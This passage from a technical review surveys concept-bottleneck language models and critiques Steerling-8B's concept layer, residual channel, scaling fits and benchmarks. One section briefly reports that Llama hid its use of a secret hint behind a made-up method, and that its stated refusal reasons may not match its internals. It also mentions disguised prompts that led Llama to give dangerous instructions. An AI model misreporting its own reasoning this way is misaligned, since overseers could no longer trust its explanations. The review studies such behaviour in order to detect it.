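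A longer list helps only if it includes concepts that change from word to word and cover grammar, facts and everything the text has mentioned so far. The concept values could also encode the missing information in their decimals, as they do in leaky image models, but then the labels would no longer describe the values. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) consider it impractical to fit everything a generator needs into a fixed list of concepts, and expect unacceptable losses in performance unless part of the model is left unnamed. Generators with named concepts therefore usually have a side channel for other information, and their designers try to keep the model from relying on it in place of the concepts.

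### Concept scores that contain the answer

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added concept layers to three pretrained language models to classify whole texts. The largest model has about 2 billion parameters. They used between 208 and 476 concepts for each dataset. They wrote a few example concepts for each class, such as "Overpriced" for negative Yelp reviews, and ChatGPT proposed the rest.

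To label the texts, they used a sentence-embedding model $\mathcal{E}$, which turns text into a vector. The score of concept $c_j$ for text $x$ is the dot product $\mathcal{E}(c_j) \cdot \mathcal{E}(x)$, which is high when the two have similar meanings. They then used the class labels to correct the scores, setting each score to zero unless it was positive and the concept was on the list for the text's true class.

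The concept layer learns to reproduce the corrected scores. The network sets negative outputs to zero, because a negative value could mean that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class. The table gives accuracy with RoBERTa-base, a small language model, as the backbone.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original scores | Corrected scores | No concept layer |
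|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 208 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 248 | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News topics (AGnews) | 216 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopaedia entries (DBpedia) | 476 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With corrected scores, adding the concept layer barely reduces accuracy. But the correction adds class information to the concept labels. The corrected score for "Overpriced" is zero for every positive review, including an enthusiastic one that complains about the prices, so learning the concept partly means learning to recognize negative reviews. VLG-CBM's image concepts had a very similar fault, and random words worked nearly as well in their place. Random words would probably do well here too, if someone assigned them to classes and corrected their scores in the same way. The column for original scores is a better guide to the accuracy the concepts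 can support, and its figures are one to five points below the ordinary model's.

Sun and colleagues also asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether the texts that most strongly activated a unit matched its name. Ratings averaged 4.12 out of 5 for their model and 2.75 for a comparison model whose concept labels came from Llama3-8B-Instruct. The comparison model had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, because labelling even those took hours. In a second task, workers preferred explanations from Sun and colleagues' model about half the time and those from the comparison model less than a third of the time. Sun and colleagues call these tests of faithfulness, but workers reading a list of concepts can judge only whether it sounds plausible.

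An experiment with the "Overpriced" unit is better evidence, because it changes the model. When Sun and colleagues switched the unit off, the model's predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about prices. This suggests that the unit affected the output mostly on relevant reviews, though the significance of the 79% depends on how common price complaints are in negative reviews generally.

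### Keeping concepts out of the side channel

For text generation, Sun and colleagues put the named concept units next to a layer of unnamed units, and a single linear layer computes the token scores from both. They fine-tuned this network on the Llama3-8B backbone. They used each dataset's class labels as its concepts, so each model has only 2 to 14 concepts, far fewer than their text classifiers or Steerling-8B.

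Nothing so far makes the output layer use the concept units. The unnamed units could encode the topic as well, and the output layer could read it from them. Sun and colleagues therefore added a linear classifier that tries to predict the concept from the unnamed units. The classifier learns to predict as well as it can, while the unnamed units learn to make its predictions uniform, so that every concept looks equally likely. This is adversarial training, and the full loss is

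$$L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{token}} + L_{\text{hide}} + L_{\text{detect}} + \lambda R(W).$$

The first two terms penalize wrong concepts and tokens. $L_{\text{hide}}$ trains the unnamed units to make the classifier fail, and $L_{\text{detect}}$ trains the classifier. $R(W)$ keeps the weights between concepts and tokens sparse. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training.

To test steering, they set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen category. The chance column shows what the result would be if the intervention had no effect.

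| Dataset | Chance | Steered correctly, no adversary | Steered correctly, with adversary | Concept accuracy, no adversary | Concept accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 57% | 82% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 50% | 69% | 95% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| News topics | 25% | 52% | 85% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 7% | 21% | 76% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Without the adversary, steering succeeded two to three times as often as chance on news and encyclopaedia entries, so Sun and colleagues are a little harsh in describing it as close to random. More importantly, the last two columns show that both versions recognize concepts equally well, so a user watching the concept units could not tell which version's output depended on them.

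The adversary cannot completely separate concepts from the rest of the text. It is linear, so it misses concepts that the unnamed units encode non-linearly. This may matter little, because the output layer is also linear and could not use such a code directly. A harder problem is that the side channel has to help choose between words such as "goal" and "penalty", and information that does so tends to reveal that the text is about sport. Removing all trace of the topic would therefore make the next word harder to predict.

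Steering also shows only that a unit can control the topic when its value is forced to 100, not how much the unit contributes at its normal values. A more direct test would replace the side channel's values and measure how often the predicted token stays the same, as Debot and Marra do for image models.

The texts became less fluent on some datasets. Sun and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the effective number of equally likely tokens at each step according to the original Llama3-8B. Perplexity was higher than for an ordinary fine-tuned model on Yelp reviews (13.0 versus 6.6) and news (18.3 versus 12.5), but lower on encyclopaedia entries (37.6 versus 41.5). They consider such differences minor because perplexity can reach 500 when text stops being fluent. Steering succeeded 86% to 93% of the time with Llama2-13B as the backbone and 62% to 85% of the time with Mistral-7B. These models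 differ in much more than size, so the results don't establish a trend with size.

Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with four concept units. Two detect whether a question is harmless or harmful, and the other two control whether the answer is harmless or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test questions correctly, and 91% of interventions on the answer succeeded. Because detection and control use different units, detecting a harmful question doesn't by itself make the answer safe, so a person or an added rule has to set the answer unit.

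### When the concept reads correctly but the text ignores it

Other generators represent each concept by a vector, as concept embedding models do, which makes interventions more complicated. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) trained models to write restaurant reviews with a chosen sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. An encoder produces 32 numbers for each attribute, and a small classifier predicts the attribute's value from them. To request a positive review, a user has to supply 32 numbers that represent "positive".

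One way to find them is to adjust the numbers until the model's own classifier outputs "positive". The search achieved this, and the training metrics showed no sign of a problem. But in four models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, only 41% to 47% of the requested attributes appeared in the text, compared with 42.5% expected from guessing. A model with 8 billion parameters also performed at chance on a simpler task with one attribute.

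The search found vectors that were three to seven times as far from the training vectors as vectors that worked. The classifier still gave the desired reading for them, but the part of the model that writes text had not been trained on anything like them. In a 1-billion-parameter model, they disturbed the network's internal values about 40 times as much as a normal vector did.

Penalizing distance from the training vectors helped. Bing and Shao got better results with a simpler method, training a small network to predict the average vector for each combination of attributes. With these averages, 55% to 76% of the attributes were correct on a combination that the models had not seen in training. Madsen and colleagues' requirement that interventions resemble what the network met in training therefore matters in practice. A concept reading can be accurate on ordinary text but useless for deciding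 how to set the concept.

### Seven hundred concepts in protein models

Ismail and colleagues used far more concepts, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. Unlike Sun and colleagues, they trained their models from scratch with the concept layer in place. The models generate proteins, which are chains of amino acids, by filling in masked positions in a sequence. Proteins are a favourable case because the vocabulary has only 33 tokens and databases already describe many proteins. The 718 concepts include 567 for protein families, biological roles and locations in the cell, 137 for organisms and their groups, and 14 for physical or chemical properties that software calculates from the sequence.

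The model predicts one value per concept for the whole protein, so the concept values can't determine which amino acid belongs at which position. For each position, a side channel supplies a vector without concept labels, and a linear layer combines it with the concept values. During training, this layer receives the true concept values, which prevents leakage through the concepts. A penalty also pushes the side channel's vector towards a right angle with the concept vector.

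Two vectors at right angles can still carry the same information. For example, $(c, 0)$ and $(0, c)$ are always at right angles, yet $c$ can be read from either one. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty encourages separation without guaranteeing it, and that some concept information can remain in the side channel.

They measured perplexity on 10,000 antibodies:

| Model | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
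|---|---|---|---|---|
| With concept layer | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| Ordinary model, LBSTER | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| Ordinary model, ESM2 | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| Properties given as input | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| Properties given as input and predicted | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |

At the two largest sizes, the concept model did better than ESM2, the ordinary model. ESM2 comes from a separate project, so this doesn't prove that a concept layer can be added without hurting performance. The models in the last two rows were trained on the same data as the concept models, and at 150 million parameters both did better than the concept model, though they had the advantage of receiving some true properties as input. Perplexity also stopped improving between 650 million and 3 billion parameters.

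To test control over single properties, Ismail and colleagues masked 5% of a protein's sequence, set one of the 14 calculated properties to its minimum or maximum, and had the model fill in the gaps. The property moved in the intended direction almost every time, over 15 percentage points more often than with the other controllable models, and the change was about three times as large as theirs. When the researchers changed water repellence and electric charge one after the other, both moved as intended 94% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. When they redesigned an approved antibody drug to repel water less, their model came second to one built specifically for such optimization.

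The 14 properties are relatively easy to control. One of them, aromaticity, is just the share of three particular amino acids in the sequence, so a linear layer can raise it by making those three more likely. The weights match this, and for electric charge they are positive for basic amino acids and negative for acidic ones. When the researchers deliberately spoiled the training of the aromaticity concept, its weights were close to zero, and they correctly predicted from this that interventions would fail. The control tests did not cover the other 704 concepts, which include biological roles whose presence in a new protein nobody can calculate so simply.

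Perplexity improved with model size, but larger models did not control the properties any better than smaller ones. Measuring perplexity alone would therefore not have shown that control had stopped improving.

### Readable parts without names in advance

Two designs from 2023 avoid concept labels altogether. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) give every word in the vocabulary 16 "sense vectors", which stay the same in every context. One sense of "science" favours "fiction" as a continuation, and another favours "replication". The representation used to predict the next token is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far:

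$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell.$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $x_j$. The model has no side channel around the senses, but an ordinary transformer computes the weights $\alpha$. A reader can therefore see which senses produced a prediction, but not why the network gave them those weights. Hewitt and colleagues say Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and they believe no architecture is.

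The fixed senses do make some edits predictable. For words such as "nurse" and "CEO", sense 10 carried much of the gender stereotype. On average, the likelier of "he" and "she" was 4.34 times as probable as the other, and removing sense 10 reduced this ratio to 2.88. The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters, including a transformer of 124 million, and its perplexity is about the same as that transformer's alone (20.1 against 20.2). In the smallest pair, the Backpack's perplexity was clearly lower (31.5 against 34.4), so its advantage shrank with size. On a grammar test, it scored 2.2 points below the transformer in the smallest pair and 5.6 points below in the largest.

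Hewitt and colleagues could not test larger Backpacks and left open whether the design would scale. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) later used a small Backpack to improve GPT-J, a model 35 times its size, by combining the two models' predictions. This method takes advantage of how easy Backpacks are to edit, but it does not make GPT-J itself interpretable.

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned existing language models to build their internal values from a stored list of vectors, called codes. At each chosen place in the network, the model finds the few codes most similar to its current values and replaces those values with the codes' sum. A code is either on or off, so it cannot carry extra information in how strongly it is active. People work out what a code means after training by looking at the texts that activate it.

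The largest model had 410 million parameters. With eight codes at a time in each attention head (the parts that move information between words), its loss was 2.74, against 2.41 without codes. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so adding codes raised the loss about as much as shrinking the model to less than half its size. The codes did affect the output, since replacing all active codes with ones for football raised the share of texts mentioning football from 7.5% to 95%. However, only the attention heads used codes in this version, and the network's other blocks did not.

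Gao and colleagues list the behaviour of codebooks at larger scale as an open question. The closest work to an answer tests a related design, in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026). Mack and colleagues trained models with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters that use a few features at a time from a very large set. The computer calculates each feature's direction from its index number instead of storing and loading a huge table. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model needed 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion. Mack and colleagues estimate that full training costs 8 to 14 times as much as for an ordinary model of similar ability. The features did at least as well on several interpretability tests as features extracted from an ordinary model after training, but people still have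 to work out what they mean.

### A bottleneck in a separate explainer

Another option is to leave the language model unchanged and train a second one to explain it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. An encoder reads the model's internal values at one layer and reduces them to 16 active concepts per token, out of a possible 32,768. A decoder, a fine-tuned copy of Llama, receives only these concepts and answers questions about what the model is doing.

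Training needs no concept labels. The encoder reads Llama's activations for 16 tokens of web text, and the decoder predicts the 16 tokens that follow. Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions. The encoder never receives the questions, so it has to extract concepts that are useful for many of them.

With more training data, the decoder predicted text better, and automatic descriptions matched the concepts' behaviour more closely. The decoder also became better at detecting when a disguised prompt had led Llama to give dangerous instructions. With 72 million tokens, it began to report that Llama was using a secret hint in a maths problem. When asked directly, Llama usually gave a clever, made-up method instead of mentioning the hint.

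Concept quality levelled off between 72 and 144 million tokens. By then, sparse autoencoders that used 50 concepts at a time did better on the same data. The bottleneck also lost important information. For one kind of disguised prompt, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the rate at which the decoder detected the danger.

These results are about scaling the explainer's training data, not the size of the model it explains. The encoder also doesn't make Llama interpretable by design, because Llama computes its answers without it. Huang and colleagues distinguish their system, which is meant to help people understand another model, from a CBM, which is meant to stand alone. Because the encoder learned to help predict web text, it may also pick out information that is present in Llama's internal values but doesn't affect Llama's answer.

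In their study of refusals, Llama usually cited the user's safety when it refused a harmful request, but the decoder named legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts mentioned legal contexts. The same description also mentioned full stops and references to future events, so the match is weak evidence. Huang and colleagues say they cannot easily test which reason is the real one. In a strict CBM, someone could set the "legal liability" concept to zero and see whether the model still refused.

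## Steerling-8B: how its concept layer works and what it costs

Steerling-8B's concept layer is part of the network that generates the text, so changing a concept can change the text. Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models, released it in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published a technical report on it that summer. For text generation, Sun and colleagues had earlier added at most 14 concepts to already trained language models. Madsen and colleagues used 33,732 concepts and trained their model from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens, with the concept layer in place throughout.

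### Filling in masked text

Most language models generate text from left to right, predicting each token from the ones before it. Steerling-8B is instead a masked diffusion model. Training draws a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $t$ by replacing it with a special mask symbol. The model learns to predict the hidden tokens.

The model generates text one block at a time, and each block starts as 64 masks. It fills in the position it is most confident about, runs again with that token in place, and repeats this until the block is full. Each position can use information from its own block and earlier blocks, but not from later ones.

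Madsen and colleagues chose this method for two main reasons. First, a concept such as "state elections" usually spans several words, which suits a model that predicts many positions together. Second, training with masks gives the model a learned representation of missing information, so a user can find out how much a word in the prompt mattered by masking it and seeing how the output changes. A left-to-right model isn't trained on text with masked words, so the same test may reveal little about a word's importance.

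### From hidden state to token scores

At each position, the model's 32 transformer layers produce a hidden state $h$, a vector of 4,096 numbers that represents the token and its context. The output layer has a vector $W_y$ of the same length for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. In an ordinary model, the score of $y$ is the dot product $h \cdot W_y$. The concept layer sits between the transformer layers and the output layer.

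Two small networks, $f$ and $g$, read $h$ and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1:

$$k = \sigma(f(h)), \qquad u = \sigma(g(h)).$$

The vector $k$ has an entry for each of the 33,732 known concepts, which training ties to human-readable labels. The vector $u$ has an entry for each of 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. Each concept also has a learned vector of its own, $K_i$ or $U_j$. The layer adds these vectors up, weighted by their activations, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the two sums leave out:

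$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}.$$

The output layer receives $\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$. Because it is linear, the score of every token splits into three parts:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k} \cdot W_y + \hat{u} \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

The known part is itself a sum, to which concept $i$ contributes $k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y)$. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position. A token's score is therefore the sum of at most 160 concept contributions and the residual's contribution.

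Both the unknown concepts and the residual are side channels. People can try to name the unknown concepts after training, but these concepts have no predefined meaning.

### Four losses

The transformer and the concept layer learn together, by minimizing the sum of four losses with equal weights:

- **Language loss:** the penalty for wrong predictions at masked positions.
- **Concept loss:** the penalty for wrong known concepts. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, typically about 150 tokens long. The model's probability that concept $c$ occurs in the chunk is $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$, where $t$ now runs over the chunk's masked tokens.
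- **Reconstruction loss:** the squared distance between $\hat{u}$ and $h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}$, where $\hat{k}^{\text{true}}$ is the known part computed from the true labels. It trains the unknown concepts to supply what the labelled ones lack.
- **Independence loss:** a penalty on linear correlation between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

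The formula in the concept loss can give a chunk a substantial probability for a concept even when no single token shows it clearly. For example, if 100 masked tokens each have an activation of 0.01, the chunk gets a probability of 63%.

Once the unknown part matches its target, the residual is zero only if the model also predicts the known concepts correctly, though Madsen and colleagues state the result without this condition. Substituting the target for $\hat{u}$ gives $\varepsilon = \hat{k}^{\text{true}} - \hat{k}$. When the displayed concepts are wrong, the residual therefore contains the exact correction, and the output layer still receives the right information.

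### Feeding in true concepts

The language loss also creates a risk of leakage. Koh and colleagues' independent training avoids it by using only true concepts. Madsen and colleagues feed in true concepts part of the time, which is called teacher forcing. The probability of doing so starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 during the main training run. They lower it because the model won't have true concepts when it is in use, so it has to learn to work with its own predictions.

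In a test on a smaller model, they let this probability fall to 0 instead of 0.5. Validation loss and benchmark scores did not change, but the match between concept vectors and their names settled near 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7 when the probability stopped at 0.5. For Steerling-8B itself, they reduced the probability from 0.5 to 0 over the final 150 billion tokens, which gradually removed the protection against leakage.

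The unknown concepts have no true values, so training sometimes substitutes their target, $h - \hat{k}^{\text{true}}$, instead. The true concepts and this target add up to exactly $h$. Early in training, both substitutions are nearly always made, so the language loss trains something close to an ordinary transformer.

### What the exact decomposition guarantees

The breakdown of a token's score is exact, which is an advantage over methods that estimate contributions after training. But the exactness follows from how the residual is defined, so it would hold for any set of concept vectors.

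For example, suppose the hidden state is $(5, 2)$ and the output vector for "goal" is $(1, 1)$, so "goal" has a score of 7. The concept "football" supplies $(3, 0)$ and the unknown concepts supply $(1, 1)$, which leaves a residual of $(1, 1)$. The contributions are 3, 2 and 2, which add up to 7. If the football vector is replaced with an unrelated one that supplies $(-2, 1)$, the residual becomes $(6, 0)$ and the contributions become −1, 2 and 6, which also add up to 7.

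Since the three parts always sum to $h$, the output layer of the finished model receives the same numbers as it would without a concept layer. The layer therefore divides up the information without limiting it while the model is in use, although Madsen and colleagues call it a bottleneck. Training does encourage the network to rely on the concepts, by randomly switching off part of the residual (10% at first, 30% in the final 150 billion tokens).

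The division also isn't unique, because with almost 135,000 concept vectors and only 4,096 dimensions, the same hidden state can be written as many different sums of concepts. The losses favour one of these sums, but whether it matches the concepts' names has to be tested separately.

Predicting an intervention's effect exactly also requires holding the residual fixed. If a user deletes "football" in the original example and keeps the residual at $(1, 1)$, the score of "goal" falls by 3, as the breakdown predicts. If the layer recomputed the residual after the deletion, the residual would become $(4, 1)$ and the score would stay at 7. The prediction also covers only the current position. If the deletion changes the token generated there, the new token becomes part of the context for later ones, and the linear formula doesn't describe its effect on them.

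The breakdown doesn't explain what happens in the 32 layers before the concept layer. Suppose the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the breakdown attributes most of the prediction to a concept for European cities. That concept would probably raise the score of "Rome" as well, so even an exact breakdown could leave out how the model retrieved the right city.

### Why the residual stayed

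The original design had no residual. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) set $\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u}$ and stressed that this design removed the direct path from the hidden state to the output. The model Guide Labs released two months later includes the residual, which restores that path.

Madsen and colleagues tested the effect of the residual on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without it, validation loss was higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual erased almost half of the model's margin over chance. They kept the residual because they did not know how this drop in performance would grow with scale.

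Part of the loss in capability may also come from how the design saves memory. Madsen and colleagues build the vectors of all the unknown concepts from the same 256 basic vectors, so the unknown part could vary in only 256 dimensions of the test model's 2,304-dimensional hidden states. In a separate test, giving every unknown concept a free vector raised the concepts' share of the output from about 80% to 90%. A model with free vectors and no residual might lose less capability, but they don't report that combination.

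Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, a more reassuring result than the test on the smaller model. The two results are compatible because the smaller model lacked the residual during training as well. The residual may matter most while the network is learning. Multiple-choice benchmarks are also less sensitive than validation loss, since a model can assign worse probabilities to every token and still rank the right answer first.

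Guide Labs has described the residual inconsistently. Its software package lists the residual as a "small correction term". *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (Guide Labs, 2026) counts it among "three interpretable components", whereas the technical report calls it an uninterpreted channel. The technical report's description is the accurate one, since the residual has no concepts or labels.

### A definition limited to particular questions

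Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They define a model as inherently interpretable only with respect to a particular kind of attribution, meaning an answer to a question such as "which concepts raised this token's score?" Its training must produce models that meet five conditions:

1. **Nativeness:** the variables named in the answer take part in computing the output.
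2. **Agreement:** the answer predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance.
3. **Validity:** the intervention resembles something the model met in training.
4. **Interpretation:** each variable's description says accurately what the variable encodes.
5. **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the rest is reported.

Madsen and colleagues call the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. The definition of coverage sets no minimum share, and in practice they count unknown concepts towards it, so a model could have high coverage even if its named concepts contributed little.

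Steerling-8B also attributes its output to the prompt and to training data, though less exactly than to concepts. For the prompt, it uses Integrated Gradients, which moves each input word's vector in small steps from the mask's vector to the word's own and adds up the output's sensitivity along the way. Madsen and colleagues say the model was trained on the states along this path, but this is clearly true only of the endpoints, because the model was trained on masks and words but never on a blend of the two.

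The system retrieves training passages that resemble the output. It compares them using another model's representations, after a small network converts Steerling-8B's representations into that format. Madsen and colleagues say that a retrieved passage is similar to the output but may have had no effect on what the model learned.

### The cost in parameters and labelling

The concept layer makes up about 4% of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each known concept needs 4,096 weights for detection and another 4,096 for its vector, or about 276 million for the full list. The unknown concepts add only about 54 million, because each needs 256 weights for detection and 256 for its vector. In the smallest model that Madsen and colleagues trained, which had a backbone of roughly 10 million parameters, the concept layer made up 89% of the model.

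The concept layer's share of the parameters shrinks because the list of concepts stays the same while the backbone grows. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts, but with the current design, one million known concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole of Steerling-8B.

Labelling the training data adds a smaller amount of compute. An annotator model with 600 million parameters processed 1.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, that takes $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or about 2% of the compute used to train Steerling-8B.

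### Ordinary and concept models at equal compute

To measure the effect on capability, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each family they chose four compute budgets, and at each budget they trained four to six model sizes, giving the smaller models more data. They then found the size with the lowest loss and fitted two curves to the results:

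$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a_L C^{\alpha_L}, \qquad P^*(C) = a_P C^{\alpha_P}.$$

Here $C$ is compute, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest loss at that budget and $P^*$ is the number of parameters that achieves it. A more negative $\alpha_L$ means loss falls faster as compute grows. A separate fit to all the models estimates $\mathcal{L}_\infty$, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets.

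| Family | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | Size exponent $\alpha_P$ | $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
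| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer raises loss by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. In a summary published with the report, they describe the slopes with and without the layer as the same. But the fitted slopes differ. With ten times the compute, loss falls by about 13% for ordinary left-to-right models and 15% for those with a concept layer. For diffusion models, the figures are about 11% and 15%. Taken literally, these fits imply that the concept models would catch up with the ordinary ones and then overtake them.

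Madsen and colleagues don't believe this either. They point out that the full concept list takes up most of a very small model, so the smallest concept models do unusually badly for their compute, which makes the improvement from small to large look steeper. The explanation is plausible, but it means that these fits can't establish how the gap behaves at large scale. The size exponent is uncertain too. For diffusion models with concepts, the table in the report gives 0.503 and the text of an appendix gives 0.686.

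The report plots the gap in loss at equal compute, the main measure of how much the concept layer worsens the model, but gives no number for it. Ordinary and concept models can be compared directly only over about a tenfold range of compute. The ordinary models used between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ operations, and the concept models between $10^{19}$ and $3.1 \times 10^{20}$. Madsen and colleagues describe the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of compute, which is true only if Steerling-8B counts as part of it. Steerling-8B used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, 760 times as many as any ordinary model.

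The experiment gives better evidence that the loss of concept models is predictable. Madsen and colleagues fitted

$$\text{loss} = \mathcal{L}_\infty + a P^{-\alpha} + b D^{-\beta}$$

to the small diffusion models with concepts, where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are fitted constants. The fit predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling-8B, and the measured loss was 2.72. A simple power law in compute predicted 2.25. An error of 0.11 nats is small for a 250-fold extrapolation, though not trivial: at the fitted slope, closing it would take almost twice the compute. Some of it may come from differences in training, since Steerling-8B had a broader mix of data and a different masking schedule from the small models. And the prediction covers only models with the concept layer, so it doesn't show how much lower the loss would have been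 without one.

We would still expect the concept layer to reduce capability only slightly. The output layer receives the full hidden state, so the concept layer can reduce capability only indirectly, through the extra training losses, the partial switching-off of the residual and the compute it uses. When Madsen and colleagues removed the residual, which made the layer a real restriction, capability fell sharply.

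### Benchmarks

Madsen and colleagues compared the base model with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. They also fine-tuned Steerling-8B to follow instructions and compared that version with five models on six benchmarks. The table below adds the average over the five base-model benchmarks that don't involve mathematics.

| Model | Training compute (Steerling-8B = 1) | Base model | Base model, without maths | Instruction-tuned |
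|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 | 51.7 |

The base model's overall score is about 11% below the average of its peers, all of which used more compute. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its maths scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 44.4, while Llama 2 scored 13.1 and DeepSeek scored 17.4. Without the two maths tests, it has the lowest average of the seven models.

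The maths result reflects the training data more than the concept layer. After the main run of 1.2 trillion tokens, Steerling-8B scored 14.0 on GSM8K, which Madsen and colleagues blamed on a shortage of mathematics and code in its training data. They added more of both in the final 150 billion tokens, and the score rose by 30 points.

Diffusion training caused a different problem. The main run hid a growing share of each text, centred on 80% by the end. The model's score on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter to 29.8, close to the 25 expected from guessing. Madsen and colleagues tested the cause by continuing training briefly in two ways. Going back to evenly spread masking raised the score to 41.6, while heavy masking left it at 28.0. The finished base model reached 46.4. At least some of its weakness on MMLU therefore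 comes from a mistake in the masking schedule, which could just as easily have happened in training a model without concepts.

LLaDA is the closest comparison because it is also a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B overall and 4 points higher when mathematics is excluded. But LLaDA was trained on different data with about twice the compute, and its scores, like those of the other models, come from published reports rather than a shared test run.

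Instruction tuning widened the gap. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the base version of Steerling-8B scored 52.3 and the base version of LLaDA 45.9. After tuning, Steerling-8B scored 50.5 and LLaDA 88.5, even though Madsen and colleagues based their tuning procedure on LLaDA's. The tuned models had to write out their answers, while base models are often scored by the probabilities they give to the options, so the scores before and after tuning aren't directly comparable. The difference between the two tuned models is still large, and its cause is unclear.

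Steerling-8B's benchmarks can't establish whether the concept layer caused its lower scores, so they don't support the claim by Madsen and colleagues that interpretability "does not come at the cost of capability". Measuring the layer's effect on capability at this size would require a second 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same data, masking schedule and compute but no concept layer, and Guide Labs has not reported training one.

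## Whether Steerling-8B's concepts kept their meaning through training

Steerling-8B's token scores split exactly into concept contributions whatever the concepts are called, so the split can't show whether a unit named "state elections" has anything to do with state elections. Madsen and colleagues checked this with four measures, on small models and throughout Steerling-8B's training. They report that all four improve as training compute grows. However, none isolates the effect of the named concepts on the output, and three were worse at the end of Steerling-8B's main training run than earlier in it.

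### How the concepts got their names

Guide Labs built the concept list with a system called Atlas. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, did much of the work:

1. Mistral processed 44 million chunks of text and wrote short tags for each, producing about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would fall into the same group. Mistral rated how well each group's tags belonged together, and Atlas discarded about 17,000 groups.
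3. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining group. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts, and some 125 further labels for tone, demographic references and safety-related topics brought the list to 33,732.
4. A smaller annotator model learned to assign these labels from 2.3 million chunks, and then labelled the whole training corpus.

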